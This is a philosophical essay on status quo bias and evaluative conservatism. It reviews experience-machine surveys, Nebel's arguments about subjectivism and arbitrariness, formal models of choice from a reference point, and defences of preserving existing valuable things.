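The prison version is weak evidence of status quo bias, because anyone might prefer a comfortable illusion to a real cell. The Monaco version is much stronger evidence. Anyone who cares about pleasure or reality has a reason to leave, but half chose to stay. They may have been attached to the life they knew or distrusted the offer. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) lists risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a possible influence.

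De Brigard did not ask his students Nozick's original question, so his study has no baseline. Dan Weijers supplied one with a different group of first-year students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). When they read Nozick's own scenario, 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. Weijers compares this with the 13% who chose reality in De Brigard's prison version, but the prospect of prison explains much of that gap.

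A fairer comparison is with the 54% who left when they knew nothing about their real life. With 24 people in that group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Even the top of that range is below 84%, but differences between the two groups of students may explain some of the gap, as Weijers notes about his own comparison.

### How much of this is the status quo?

Weijers then tried to measure the influences separately by changing the scenario in stages. In the final version, a stranger named Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, so neither is his status quo. According to his later slides, Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, the changes had these effects on the share of students who favoured the machine:

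- Removing factors he considered irrelevant to Nozick's question added 16 percentage points.
- Asking what a stranger should do, instead of what the student should do, added 12.
- Making the status quo neutral added another 12.

Together these add up to 40 percentage points, which would lower support for reality from 84% to about 44%. Weijers concluded that the final scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

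The direct effect of the status quo is less than a third of the total, and the order of the changes may have affected its size. But the effect is fairly consistent. In an earlier round with first-year students in Wellington, Weijers found that 45 of 93 favoured the machine for an ordinary stranger and 75 of 124 did so when the status quo was neutral, again a difference of about 12 points.

Some of the other 28 points may also come from attachment to the current life. A student deciding for herself has a home and friends in reality but no such ties to the stranger's life. Weijers may have removed a bias by asking about a stranger, but he also removed what Cohen calls personal value.

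Basil Smith's *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011) criticised De Brigard for using small samples and overlooking relationships. A person who leaves the machine loses everyone she thinks she knows, while Nozick never makes clear whether people who enter it would keep the experience of their relationships. When Smith surveyed a more varied group in two countries and stressed that leaving would mean starting again in reality, 71% stayed in the machine. This is the closest to a replication of De Brigard's 59%, and Weijers suggests that the extra emphasis explains most of the difference. Smith doubted that surveys could settle the matter, because people filling in a form can't put themselves in the position of someone facing such a decision.

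Weijers later tested the importance of relationships with American adults online. He asked them to say what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on others and assuming that the machine worked perfectly. Of 140 people, 42% said they should enter it. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. Of these, 68% said they should enter.

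Both groups were living in reality when they got the offer, so a simple preference for the current state can't explain the 26-point difference. But the difference doesn't show that people value their particular friends in the way Cohen describes. A life in reality without friends and family is worse by almost any standard, so someone who only wanted the best life available would also be more willing to leave it.

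In *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reduced the disruption in another way, by comparing the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. People were more willing to take the pill. This could mean that much of the resistance to the machine came from having to abandon an existing life, since someone who takes a pill can stay at home among the people she knows. It could also mean that people value reality, because the pill cuts them off from it less.

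Some philosophers respond to these surveys by arguing that trained judgement is more reliable than the public's, an objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses. Weijers found no statistically significant difference between his philosophy and marketing students, but this is weak evidence against the objection because first-year students have had little training.

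A conservative could accept all of these results. If a woman has spent thirty years in the machine, her memories and projects are there, and she may have reason to keep them, much as the bride has reason to keep her wedding dress. De Brigard's students had no such history. They had known about their imaginary life in the machine for a minute or two, and about half still turned down the life in Monaco. Either they imagined the attachments they would have had and gave them proper weight, or reading that one of the two lives was already theirs was enough to sway them.

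## Is it irrational to prefer something because it is the status quo?

About half of De Brigard's students turned down the life in Monaco after reading that they already had a different one. To call this irrational, a critic needs an account of what makes a preference irrational. Many economists think that a person's reasons come from her own preferences but also treat status quo bias as a mistake. Nebel argues that they can't plausibly hold both views.

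Nebel borrows a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Objectivists think that people have reasons to prefer an outcome because of what the outcome is like. Subjectivists think a person has a reason for a preference only when having it would help her satisfy some other preference. David Hume held an extreme version of this view, claiming that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Most modern subjectivists add limits, such as requiring that a person would keep the preference if fully informed, or that it not be arbitrary. Nebel argues that neither requirement excludes status quo bias.

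### Would better information remove the bias?

A subjectivist can judge someone's preferences by what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and chose effective means to her ends. By this standard, a man may be making a mistake if he stays in a badly paid job because it is familiar and he knows nothing about the alternatives, since he might leave if he found out more. But researchers have also found status quo bias where people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about the current option. In those cases, more information would give them no obvious reason to change their minds.

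The subjectivist could add that an ideal chooser doesn't know which option is the status quo. Nebel compares this to John Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents. Rawls recognised that he was assuming talents to be morally irrelevant. Hiding the status quo from the ideal chooser likewise assumes that being the status quo is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute. The stipulation also doesn't explain why preferring the status quo would be irrational, just as defining your ideal self as someone who doesn't drink coffee doesn't explain why it is irrational to want so much coffee.

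A better reply for the subjectivist is that people can choose poor means to their own ends. The heir in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's question presumably wants his inheritance to grow at a risk he can live with, and doesn't care about municipal bonds for their own sake. If he keeps the bonds when another investment would serve those aims better, he fails by his own standards. So a subjectivist can criticise status quo bias in choices of means, which covers much of the experimental evidence. She can't use this reply against someone who wants an existing thing for its own sake and still wants it after thinking it over.

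### Is the preference arbitrary?

The political philosopher Fabienne Peter calls status quo bias irrational because it is arbitrary. In the car question, for example, a colour was the status quo only because the experimenters had picked it. Nebel asks what a subjectivist can mean by "arbitrary". He starts with Parfit's case of Future Tuesday Indifference, in which a man cares about avoiding pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the calendar could have been different.

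Most people find it irrational to mind future agony less because it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit explains this by saying that a preference is arbitrary when no fact about the two options supports it, and agony is as bad on a Tuesday as on a Wednesday. Subjectivists can't accept this explanation, because they deny that facts about pain give people reasons that don't depend on what they want.

She needs a definition of arbitrariness that doesn't mention such reasons. Nebel tries one based on David Lewis's distinction between natural properties, which mark real divisions in the world, and artificial ones. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before the year 3000, or blue and someone observes it afterwards. A collector who wants only grue emeralds seems arbitrary, perhaps because the category is artificial. The property of falling on a Tuesday looks artificial too.

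Negative Nancy is a counterexample to this definition. Her greatest aim in life is to count negatively charged particles. She doesn't enjoy counting them and has no false beliefs about them. Negative charge is about as natural as a property can be, yet her aim seems as arbitrary as the collector's. The subjectivist could weaken the claim, so that an artificial category is sufficient but not necessary to make a preference arbitrary. But being the current state of affairs isn't artificial in the way that being grue is. At worst, "now" resembles "here" or "I", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Preferring an outcome because it is better for *me* also depends on who is speaking, and hardly anyone thinks that irrational.

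The last suggestion is that a status quo is arbitrary when people reached it arbitrarily. In Traffic Genie, a genie offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right. The switch would cause no extra accidents, the signs would reverse by magic, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left. The suggested explanation is that the legislators who first chose the left had no view about which side was better.

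Nebel replies that the motives behind the original choice don't matter. If left-handed people had chosen the left because of a superstition that everybody has since abandoned, Parliament still wouldn't have a reason to keep to the left, even though the choice had a motive. And a practice that began without a motive might be worth keeping today. He thinks the left has no good feature that would give Parliament a reason to prefer it for its own sake, and subjectivists don't believe in reasons of that kind.

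But a subjectivist can explain the verdict without mentioning history or objective reasons. Members of Parliament want safe and fast roads, and both sides provide these equally well, so nothing they want favours driving on the left. If the genie also offered to prevent one death a year, their own aims would favour the switch. Traffic Genie causes the subjectivist less trouble than Nebel suggests. She has more trouble with a member who wants left-hand traffic to continue for its own sake and would forgo saving a life each year to keep it. She can say that most people want something else, but not that he is irrational.

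The subjectivist's most consistent reply is to agree with Sharon Street, who has defended Future Tuesday Indifference, and say that the man with this attitude, Negative Nancy and the member of Parliament are all strange but not irrational. Nebel answers that the subjectivist must then permit status quo bias too, since someone might find it soothing that things stay as they are, or might value continuity because of a tradition their ancestors started.

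He seems to be right about preferences of this kind. They may still be irrational, because objectivism may be true and objectivists can criticise them. But an objectivist critic has to claim that a thing's existence gives nobody a reason to keep it, and Cohen's principle, which Nebel uses to justify some of these preferences, denies this.

### Does an adapted preference settle what is good for someone?

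Dale Dorsey raises a different worry in *Preferences, Welfare, and the Status-Quo Bias* (2010). People often come to want what they are likely to get. Amartya Sen's examples are a beggar without hope and a housewife whose husband dominates her, both of whom may lower their desires to cope. Dorsey argues that such a preference lacks authority over the person's well-being, meaning that having it isn't enough to make the preferred life better for her. His argument doesn't require her to be irrational, so it could succeed even if Nebel is right about subjectivism.

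Dorsey bases the argument on a principle he calls Independence, which says that whether one outcome is better for a person than another, at a given time, doesn't depend on which is more likely to happen. Suppose a woman's chance of a job in Rome falls from 70% to 30%, and she starts to think that she wouldn't have enjoyed Rome anyway. If Independence is true, the fall in her chances didn't make the job worse for her, so a preference that changes with the odds is a poor guide to what is good for her.

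Dorsey's main case is Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer and spent years training. After many rejections she became a painter, and to avoid further frustration she brought herself to prefer the life of a great painter to that of a great dancer. Dorsey denies that this preference makes the painter's life better for her. He explains this by status quo bias, where the status quo includes the future Erin expects as well as her present position. He can't say that painting is objectively worse, as one could about domination.

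Nebel thinks Independence is too strong. Switching to the metric system may be worse for the United States only because Americans already use another system and would have to pay to convert. In that case, the better system for them depends on which one they already have, and nobody thinks that is a bias.

Dorsey could answer by describing the outcomes more fully. "Using metric after an expensive conversion" may be worse than "carrying on with miles", however likely each is. Nebel allows that someone might restrict Independence to avoid his objection, but he doubts that the restricted version would still rule out status quo bias. He has good reason to doubt it. If Dorsey may include the cost of conversion in the description, a conservative may include the loss of an existing thing, and compare "keeping the old statue" with "destroying the old statue to get a new one". Which of these is better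 needn't depend on the odds either.

Nebel's other objection concerns the attitudes people use to compare lives. To be a great basketball player, he would need far more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy, and it isn't obvious why he should set aside his current attitudes when he asks which life would be better for him. Similarly, someone with a disability may have projects and relationships that grew out of it, and may reasonably judge her life by them. The argument is also plausible for Erin, if she has come to love painting. It is dangerous in the housewife's case, because her attitudes also grew out of her situation and might seem to justify it. Nebel avoids that result by appealing to his objectivism, which holds that the domination itself gives her reasons not to want it.

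He also denies that Erin's new preference is justified just because it spares her frustration. Preferring painting might be good for her even if painting isn't better for her, just as believing something without evidence might be comforting. He leaves open whether her preference has authority. If she learned that she could succeed as a dancer, she would have some reason to remain a painter, since she would otherwise lose her idea of herself as one, but he thinks this reason may be very weak. He can therefore accept much of what Dorsey wanted to say about Erin without treating every preference for the status quo as suspect.

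### Preferences that depend on the starting point

Subjectivists and objectivists agree that people shouldn't contradict themselves. If a woman won't trade a mug for chocolate when she has the mug, and won't trade the chocolate for the mug when she has the chocolate, she seems to prefer each to the other, and nobody can rationally hold both preferences at once.

Tversky and Kahneman avoid the contradiction by giving her a separate set of preferences for each reference point. If x is the mug and y is the chocolate, she prefers the mug when she has the mug (x ≻x y) and the chocolate when she has the chocolate (y ≻y x). The letter directly after the sign shows what she has now. The two preferences are consistent, just as the same person can find a room warm after coming in from the snow and cool after coming out of a sauna.

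Frederic Schick, in *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value* (1999), also defends people who value things by their gains and losses. As Nebel describes his account, people value outcomes under a description, so "having a mug when I started with a mug" and "having a mug when I started with chocolate" can differ in value. Nebel objects that this would excuse nearly every effect of wording. Someone who preferred "200 of 600 people are saved" to "400 of 600 people die" could say that these, too, are different outcomes, so we need more than consistency to judge which differences are worth caring about.

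Still, consistency has practical consequences, which a numerical example can show. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 100, 104 and 108, and a conservative has a premium of 5. She adds 5 to whatever she already has:

| What she has now | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Her choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 104 | 108 | C |
| B | 100 | 109 | 108 | B |
| C | 100 | 104 | 113 | C |

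If she has A, she won't trade it for B, and if she has B, she won't trade it for C. But she will trade A for C. Each row of the table is an ordinary ranking once the reference points are included. If we ignored them, she would seem to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is circular.

She does behave oddly. If she starts with A and is offered C, she accepts and ends with 108. If somebody first replaces her A with B as a favour, she turns C down and ends with 104. The favour leaves her 4 points worse off, whereas a person who only maximised value would have ended with C either way.

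But the value she can miss out on this way is limited. After any offer, she has either accepted it or kept something worth at most 5 points less. Each swap she accepts raises the value of what she has by more than 5 points, so if she loses things only by swapping them, she always ends up within 5 points of the best option anyone offered her. If the extra value she required grew with the value of what she had, as it would under loss aversion with a λ of 2, she might end up with only half the value of the best offer.

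For the same reason, she can't trade her way back to A. She would have to give up something worth more than 105 for something worth 100, and she always refuses such swaps. This protects her from a money pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* describes as a situation in which people who violate some requirement of rationality, but are otherwise rational, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. The conservative may still miss small gains.

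### Formal models of choice with a status quo

Economists have worked out general conditions under which choices that favor the status quo are consistent. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, developed two models, one more general than the other, that allow for the bias and include standard choice theory as a special case. In their later, broader model, from *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), a person whose status quo is x first rules out every option that doesn't appeal to her from the perspective of x, then chooses the best of the rest. If she has no status quo, she chooses the best of all the options, as in the standard theory.

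They derive this model from a few axioms, including a technical condition about continuity. Three of them do most of the work:

- For any given status quo, a person chooses consistently. If she picks an option from a long list, she also picks it from a shorter list that contains it.
- Being the status quo never hurts an option in a choice between two. If she would choose y over x when neither is the status quo, she would also choose y when it is. And if she gives up x for y, she would also choose y when she has neither.
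- A hopeless status quo doesn't matter. Someone who must choose between a job in Boston, a job in San Diego and homelessness picks the same city whether or not homelessness is what happens by default.

The conservative with her premium of 5 satisfies all three axioms. Starting from A, she finds only C appealing, so she chooses it over A. She also satisfies a stronger axiom, which requires that if she would choose an option from a set when she has something else, she would choose only that option from the set once she has it. Güney and Richter's *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) describes a closely related chooser, who picks the option with the highest value after subtracting the cost of switching to it. A premium of 5 is like a switching cost of 5 for every swap.

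The models show that status quo bias can be orderly, but not that it is justified. Masatlioglu and Ok describe the later model as one of bounded rationality, in which the status quo imposes a "psychological" constraint. They admit that the third axiom may be unrealistic, since a bad job in New York might still affect how someone compares Boston with San Diego. In their model a person can have status quo bias without an endowment effect in prices, so an experiment that finds no gap between buying and selling prices doesn't rule out the bias.

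### Who decides what counts as the status quo?

The axioms don't cover how the status quo changes over time. Suppose a second woman gives the 5 points to whatever somebody calls the current option, even if she has something else. She has C, which is worth 108. A salesman tells her that B is now the current version. With the 5 points, B scores 109, so she trades C for it. He then tells her that A is the current version. A now scores 105 against 104 for B, so she takes A.

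Now he offers her C again for a fee worth 2 points. C minus the fee scores 106, which beats A at 105, so she pays. She has C again, as at the start, but is 2 points poorer. He can repeat this as often as he likes. He could also skip the last step and offer her options worth 96, 92, 88 and so on, calling each one current, and she would lose 4 points every time.

Every one of her choices fits Masatlioglu and Ok's model if the label counts as her status quo. The trouble is that the salesman decides what the status quo is. This isn't strictly a money pump, because if she saw all the offers coming, she would compare C with C minus 2 points and refuse the first trade. She loses because she treats each offer separately, as people filling in a form usually do. American drivers who accept whichever insurance their state makes the default are in a similar position, though they may take the default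 as advice.

The conservative isn't entirely safe either. Suppose a thief takes her C, leaves B in its place and later offers to reverse the exchange. If B now counts as her status quo, C offers a gain of only 4, so she refuses to take it back. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) suggest that in a sequence of choices, a plausible reference point is whatever the person selected at the previous stage, as long as it is still available. She last chose C, so under this rule she takes it back. A sensible conservative therefore needs to say how large her premium is and what counts as the status quo, which other people's labels or thefts shouldn't determine.

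### Refusing what one cannot compare

The economist Michael Mandler objects to the idea that people have a new set of preferences for every starting point. He argues that this treats one person as several, which makes many claims about preferences untestable and leaves no way to tell whether a choice made her better or worse off. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), he proposes that people have a single, unchanging set of preferences that is incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good.

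Suppose a woman can compare jobs only when one is better in both pay and free time. Her present job scores 5 for pay and 5 for free time. Another scores 8 and 3, and she can't say which is better. She doesn't find them equal, because then a small improvement in one would settle the choice, and she still couldn't choose if her present job's pay score rose to 6.

If she treats every hard choice as one she can make either way, she can end up worse off. She might move to the job with 8 and 3, and then to one with 4 and 4, because she can't compare those two either. The last job is worse than her first in both respects. She can prevent this by changing jobs only when the new one is clearly better, but then she will often seem to have status quo bias. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, concludes that the endowment effect and loss aversion in people's choices are consequences of rationality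 and don't violate it.

The policy isn't perfect, as the supplement to *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in Psychological Review, points out, citing Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). Suppose someone has two bicycles, one scoring 8 for speed and 2 for comfort, and the other 2 for speed and 8 for comfort. She can't compare the first with a bicycle that scores 3 and 9, or the second with one that scores 9 and 3, so she declines both swaps. If she had made both, her fast bicycle and her comfortable one would each score a point higher for both speed and comfort.

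Mistakes like this seem to be rare. The article simulated pairs of traders with the same incomplete preferences and the same 50 offers, running each comparison a million times. A trader who kept the status quo in every unclear case often ended up with definitely better goods than a trader who chose at random in those cases. The reverse happened 0.24% of the time. A trader who stayed consistent with her own past choices did better than the status quo trader 0.34% of the time and never did worse, but this advantage disappeared if she sometimes forgot those choices. The simulations show that keeping the status quo is a good policy for people with incomplete preferences, but they don't show that most people have such preferences, because the traders were given them by design.

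The article also reports a study that tries to explain mug prices this way. It asked 470 students about a pictured university mug and used 464 of their answers. On average, sellers would sell above $11.23 and buyers would buy below $7.02. Two more groups imagined choosing between the mug and money. One group completed a sentence about when they would take the money and gave an average of $9.50. The other completed a sentence about when they would take the mug and gave an average of $7.36. Neither group imagined owning the mug, yet the gap between them was about half the gap between sellers and buyers. *Choices without preferences* attributes this to people's reluctance to commit themselves at prices where they are unsure of the mug's value. Ownership may still add something, since the mugs were hypothetical and the gap between sellers and buyers was wider.

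Other evidence for incomplete preferences is suggestive. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which people could pick several options from each menu. Models with stable preferences explained the choices of nearly 60% of them well, but those models include people who are merely indifferent between some options, so the figure doesn't show how many have incomplete preferences. Gerasimou (2015) also derives status quo bias from one fixed, incomplete set of preferences, and uses the same idea to explain why people put off choosing.

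A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability* objects that if people gain something by not trading, such as avoiding regret, they should also refuse trades they slightly favour. Incomparability then isn't needed to explain the refusals. Mandler's chooser would accept a slight but clear improvement, such as the same job with an extra day's holiday. If people often refuse such improvements, his account is at best incomplete.

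Cohen's conservative keeps the old statue even though she grants that the new one would be better, and Mandler's policy gives her no reason to do this. As Nebel notes, Mandler justifies keeping the status quo by the good effects of doing so, which is very different from giving a reason to preserve the thing itself. Mandler's account fits people who can't say which of two fine statues is better and so leave the old one standing. That probably describes many real disputes about old buildings and works of art, where nobody can put numbers on the value of each option.

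### What if there is no single scale of value?

The conservative's preferences did not form a circle because A, B and C had fixed values on one scale. The philosopher Larry Temkin doubts that such a scale always exists. He imagines a long life containing two years of excruciating torture. That life seems better than an equally long one with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of torture that is slightly milder still. After enough steps, we reach a life whose only extra burden is one more mosquito bite a month. Each life seems better than the next, yet the last seems much better than the first. Temkin suggests that how good an outcome is may depend on what we compare it with.

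If so, there may be no overall ranking to guide a choice. Nebel tentatively proposes that people could then compare every option with the status quo and choose the one that improves on it most. For example, a committee filling a vacancy might ask how much better each applicant would be than having nobody, even if every applicant is worse than some other in a direct comparison. This would give the status quo a special role in practical reasoning and help explain why preferences that depend on a starting point might be reasonable.

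The proposal runs into difficulty when people choose more than once. Someone with two years of torture ahead of her compares it with the mosquito bites and switches. The bites are now her status quo, and the life one step back in the series, with slightly worse discomfort for half as long, seems better, so she switches again. If she is then offered only the next life back each time, she accepts every offer and returns to the torture. She could avoid this by always comparing her options with the life she started from, but after her first switch that life is no longer the status quo. Nebel doesn't claim to have solved Temkin's problem, only that the idea is worth considering.

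## Does valuing existing things answer the charge of bias?

Objectivists call a preference irrational when nothing about the preferred option supports it. Cohen's conservative can reply that replacing the town's old statue would destroy something valuable, which is a reason to keep it. But a person with status quo bias would find the same reason convincing.

### Cohen's footnote

Cohen thought he didn't need to answer the charge because, as he explained in a footnote, Bostrom and Ord limit their article to the consequences of a change, and his principle isn't about promoting good consequences.

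Nebel thinks this doesn't follow. A principle about what people have reason to do can affect which outcomes are better, even if it doesn't require people to bring about the best outcome. Rawls, for example, didn't derive his principles of justice from the goal of maximising good, but he could still think the world is better in one respect when people follow them. Nebel takes from Temkin the more general idea that acting rightly can make an outcome better.

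Nebel illustrates this with a case called Lifebuoy. Two strangers are drowning, and you could save both by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Many people think you shouldn't take it. If we count only deaths, taking the lifebuoy has the better outcome, because one person dies instead of two. But he finds it plausible that the outcome is better overall if you let your mother keep it, because you then act rightly.

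Suppose each death counts for −100 and the wrong of killing your mother for −120. Leaving her alone scores −100 − 100 = −200, and taking the lifebuoy scores −100 − 120 = −220. If the wrong counts for only −50, taking the lifebuoy scores −150 and is the better outcome, though still worse in one respect. Nebel says that anyone who doubts that rightness can outweigh a life can adjust the case until the outcomes are otherwise about equal, so that rightness breaks the tie.

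Cohen's principle works the same way. If the town has a reason to keep the old statue, then an outcome in which it acts on that reason is better in one respect. The principle therefore affects how good outcomes are, and the reversal test applies to it. Strict consequentialists would object that the rightness of an act can't make its outcome good, since the outcome is what makes the act right. But as Nebel points out, they are unlikely to accept Cohen's principle anyway.

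In this argument, any extra value in the outcome where the statue survives comes from a reason the town already had to keep it, so a conservative can't use that value as evidence that the reason exists.

### What follows if the principle is true

Nebel's central claim is that if evaluative conservatism is true, it matters whether a valuable thing already exists and would be lost, although critics treat these facts as irrelevant. Losing a valuable thing is then worse than failing to gain an equally valuable one. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can therefore give Bostrom and Ord the explanation they asked for, which is that either change would damage something valuable, such as our present ways of life or our culture's idea of itself.

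If there is reason to preserve what has developed around the present level, that reason would make the level a local optimum wherever it happened to be. The conservative therefore doesn't have to believe that the present level is a local optimum by coincidence.

Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the reason to preserve may be weaker than the reasons for enhancement. The principle also covers only some of the status quo preferences that psychologists have found. It doesn't justify the heir's choice to keep his municipal bonds, since bonds have no final value. It doesn't justify rating things higher because they are old, since Cohen denied that a thing gains particular value by lasting longer. It also doesn't justify omission bias, since preserving a thing can require action.

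New Coke shows that it can be hard to tell when Cohen's principle applies. In 1985, the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done better in blind tastings, and customers objected to losing the original. Nebel doesn't think the principle supports them, because the original drink wasn't valuable for its own sake. But he adds that some people might see it as part of their culture, in which case the principle could apply. Someone who simply dislikes the change has an incentive to see it that way.

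Nebel's most persuasive example is the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives Job ten children and twice as many animals as before. Nebel thinks that in one important respect Job should not prefer the new situation, because new children don't make up for the ones who died. If Job valued his animals only as wealth, he would have no similar reason to regret exchanging his old herd for a larger one.

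Nobody would call Job biased for refusing to exchange his children, but that could be because he loves them, because they had their own lives to lose, or because somebody killed them. None of these explanations relies on the reason Cohen gives for sparing *David*. Nebel admits that love is closer to what Cohen calls personal value, and he offers the example as an analogy for how people should value things they have no personal connection to. A critic can accept the judgement about Job but reject the analogy.

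### Is the defence circular?

Suppose a critic suspects that someone wants to keep the statue only because it is already there. The person replies that people have a reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, since it would clearly be wrong to break up *David* to make a better statue. But the critic distrusts this kind of judgement, because the critic thinks it is distorted by the statue's already being there, which the defence counts as a reason to keep it.

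Nebel's argument isn't logically circular, because he claims only that some status quo bias is rational if the principle is true. He acknowledges that he hasn't given a new argument for the principle, and he warns that people may use it to rationalise their bias. The critic would herself be arguing in a circle if she simply assumed that existence can't matter.

More judgements about *David* wouldn't help much. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the principle has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 90% chance that a thoughtful person would want to spare *David*. If it is false, there is still an 80% chance, because of bias. Learning that she wants to spare *David* then raises the probability of the principle from 50% to about 53%. Asking more people adds little if we don't know how common the bias is. Cohen claimed that everyone sane is conservative to some degree, but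 a widespread bias would explain that as well as a widely recognised reason would.

Judgements that bias rarely produces would be better evidence for the principle. If a thoughtful person had a 60% chance of making some judgement when the principle was true and a 20% chance when it was false, hearing her make it would raise the principle's probability from 50% to 75%. A defender could instead offer an argument that doesn't rely on preferences for existing things and whose premises the critic accepts.

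Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that someone can share Cohen's objection to treating a statue as a "vessel of aesthetic value" without favouring existing things over new ones. The example, from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, is Jill, a painter who cares about making particular paintings. She isn't trying to maximise the amount of art in the world, but she has no special interest in preserving art either. Quigley adds that she might even destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be less valuable. She neither treats her work as a vessel of value nor prefers what already exists. So the conservative still needs a reason to favour existing things.

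### Reasons that come from the thing itself

The reason to conserve a thing might come from its own qualities. In *Warrants to conserve* (2021), Jonathan Stanhope finds four explanations in Cohen's work for why people shouldn't sacrifice existing valuable things. He criticises three and develops the fourth, in which certain first-order properties of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it. For a statue, these properties might include its grace or the quality of its carving. Stanhope says his proposal bypasses status quo bias rather than trying to make it respectable.

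This account lets someone defend *David* by pointing to its beauty, without mentioning that it exists. The heir can't point to any similar quality in his bonds. But *Eve* would be even more beautiful, so the defender of *David* also has to claim that beauty gives people a stronger reason to keep a beautiful thing than to make a more beautiful one. The defense depends on that claim, and someone with status quo bias would readily accept it, so bias could still be the reason the defender accepts it.

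Nebel proposes a different ground for preserving valuable things in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*. He thinks that people who would happily replace such things treat value like mass, which isn't lost when one 3-gram object replaces another. Nebel denies that people hold a quantity of value in this way. He thinks they are worth caring about for their own sakes, which he calls having status-value, and that things can go well or badly for them. He argues that we have reason to preserve something with status-value if being preserved is good for it.

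This doesn't give us the same kind of reason to create a replacement. Many philosophers think that coming into existence can't be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. On this view, killing one person and creating another harms the first without making things better for the second. This favours existing people without assuming that existence adds to their value.

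This defence of conservatism comes closest to meeting the critic's demand, because philosophers accept the claim about coming into existence for reasons unrelated to keeping statues. It also avoids some awkward results of Cohen's principle. A pleasant sensation seems to have final value, so the principle gives you some reason to keep it even if you could replace it with a more pleasant one. Nebel replies that we care about pleasure for the sake of the person who feels it. The Nazi Party could fare well or badly, but it isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

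The argument is less secure for works of art. Nebel is inclined to think that chipping a sculpture is bad for it and that grinding it up is worse, but he doesn't insist that sculptures have a good of their own. If only sentient beings have one, his account applies to Job's children but not to *David*. Bias could also affect this part of the argument. Someone who doesn't want *David* destroyed may easily come to feel that destruction would be bad for *David*, and because a statue has no feelings or aims, it is hard to check whether she is right.

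In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien argues that the usual examples don't favour Cohen's view over ordinary theories of value, and replaces them with two histories that have no beginning or end. In the first, someone destroys a valuable thing that has always existed. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both, but only the first history includes its destruction. O'Brien thinks that anyone who shares Cohen's attitude will prefer the second history, and that this supports Cohen over many non-conservative theories.

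According to Quigley, O'Brien also rules out a selfish preference for living alongside the thing, by stipulating that it exists throughout the chooser's life in both histories. But this doesn't rule out bias, because one history contains a loss and the other a gain. A person who judged histories by their changes might score them −100 and +100, and so prefer the one with the gain even with a λ of 1. Quigley also doubts that the case explains why everyday conservatism is so strong, because it is very abstract and we would hardly question the sanity of someone who saw no difference between the two histories.

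### Reasons that come from attachment

Scheffler bases these reasons on people's attitudes. He thinks that valuing a thing involves being attached to it, and that people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with. Nobody is acquainted with a statue that doesn't exist yet, so the reasons favour existing things.

Nebel finds this more plausible than Cohen's version but too narrow. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature himself, but he thinks he has some reason to preserve both, as well as wilderness that no human has ever visited. Quigley replies that the loss of opera would harm the people who love it. He doubts that any reason to preserve unvisited wilderness belongs to the ordinary disposition that Cohen was trying to explain.

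Quigley's own account replaces acquaintance with familiarity, which grows with time and attention. People become attached to what is familiar, and losing it hurts them. Existing things are the easiest to become familiar with, but people can also become familiar with things that don't exist yet. If someone has spent years designing her dream house, it seems better to build it for her than to build a slightly better house that she finds alien, although neither house exists yet.

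Quigley also uses Nebel's example of All Souls, an Oxford college Cohen loved. Suppose someone has just changed it into a slightly more valuable institution, and pressing a button would bring the old college back. A person who simply preferred the current state would leave the new college alone. Cohen's principle also favours the new college, because it is the one that exists, and Quigley notes that Cohen saw this as a shortcoming. Quigley thinks conservatives would want to press the button while they were still attached to the old college, but that this wish would fade.

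So a simple preference for the current state can't explain the wish to restore the old college. Loss aversion might, if people's reference point is still the old college. They would then feel its disappearance as a loss until they got used to the new one, which would produce the same gradual fading that Quigley describes.

Bias can lead to nearly the same choices as Quigley's account. He suggests that a conservative might treat a familiar thing as worth 1.2 times its objective value. She would then refuse the same swaps as a person with a λ of 1.2 who counted the statues as separate goods. Quigley doesn't deny that attachment is a psychological tendency, but he questions whether we should want to get rid of it. He argues that someone who always looks for improvements, in her marriage for instance, will probably be less happy than someone who accepts much of what she has. This defence isn't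 circular, because it relies on the value of contentment and not on a reason to keep existing things. Psychologists could test the claim about happiness.

The drawback is that a value-maximiser has little left to reject. She can count the pain of losing a familiar statue and the benefits of a contented character. The statue's value of 100 already included the townspeople's affection for it, so adding a premium for their attachment would count that affection twice. Quigley accepts that, on his account, conservatism doesn't conflict with maximising value.

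He also accepts that people could in principle have good reason to give up their conservatism, though he finds this hard to imagine. And he thinks people can be attached to unjust laws. Losing such laws is then a real harm, even though the attachment is unjustified. His argument therefore defends a moderate tendency to keep things, but it can't show that any particular refusal to swap is right.

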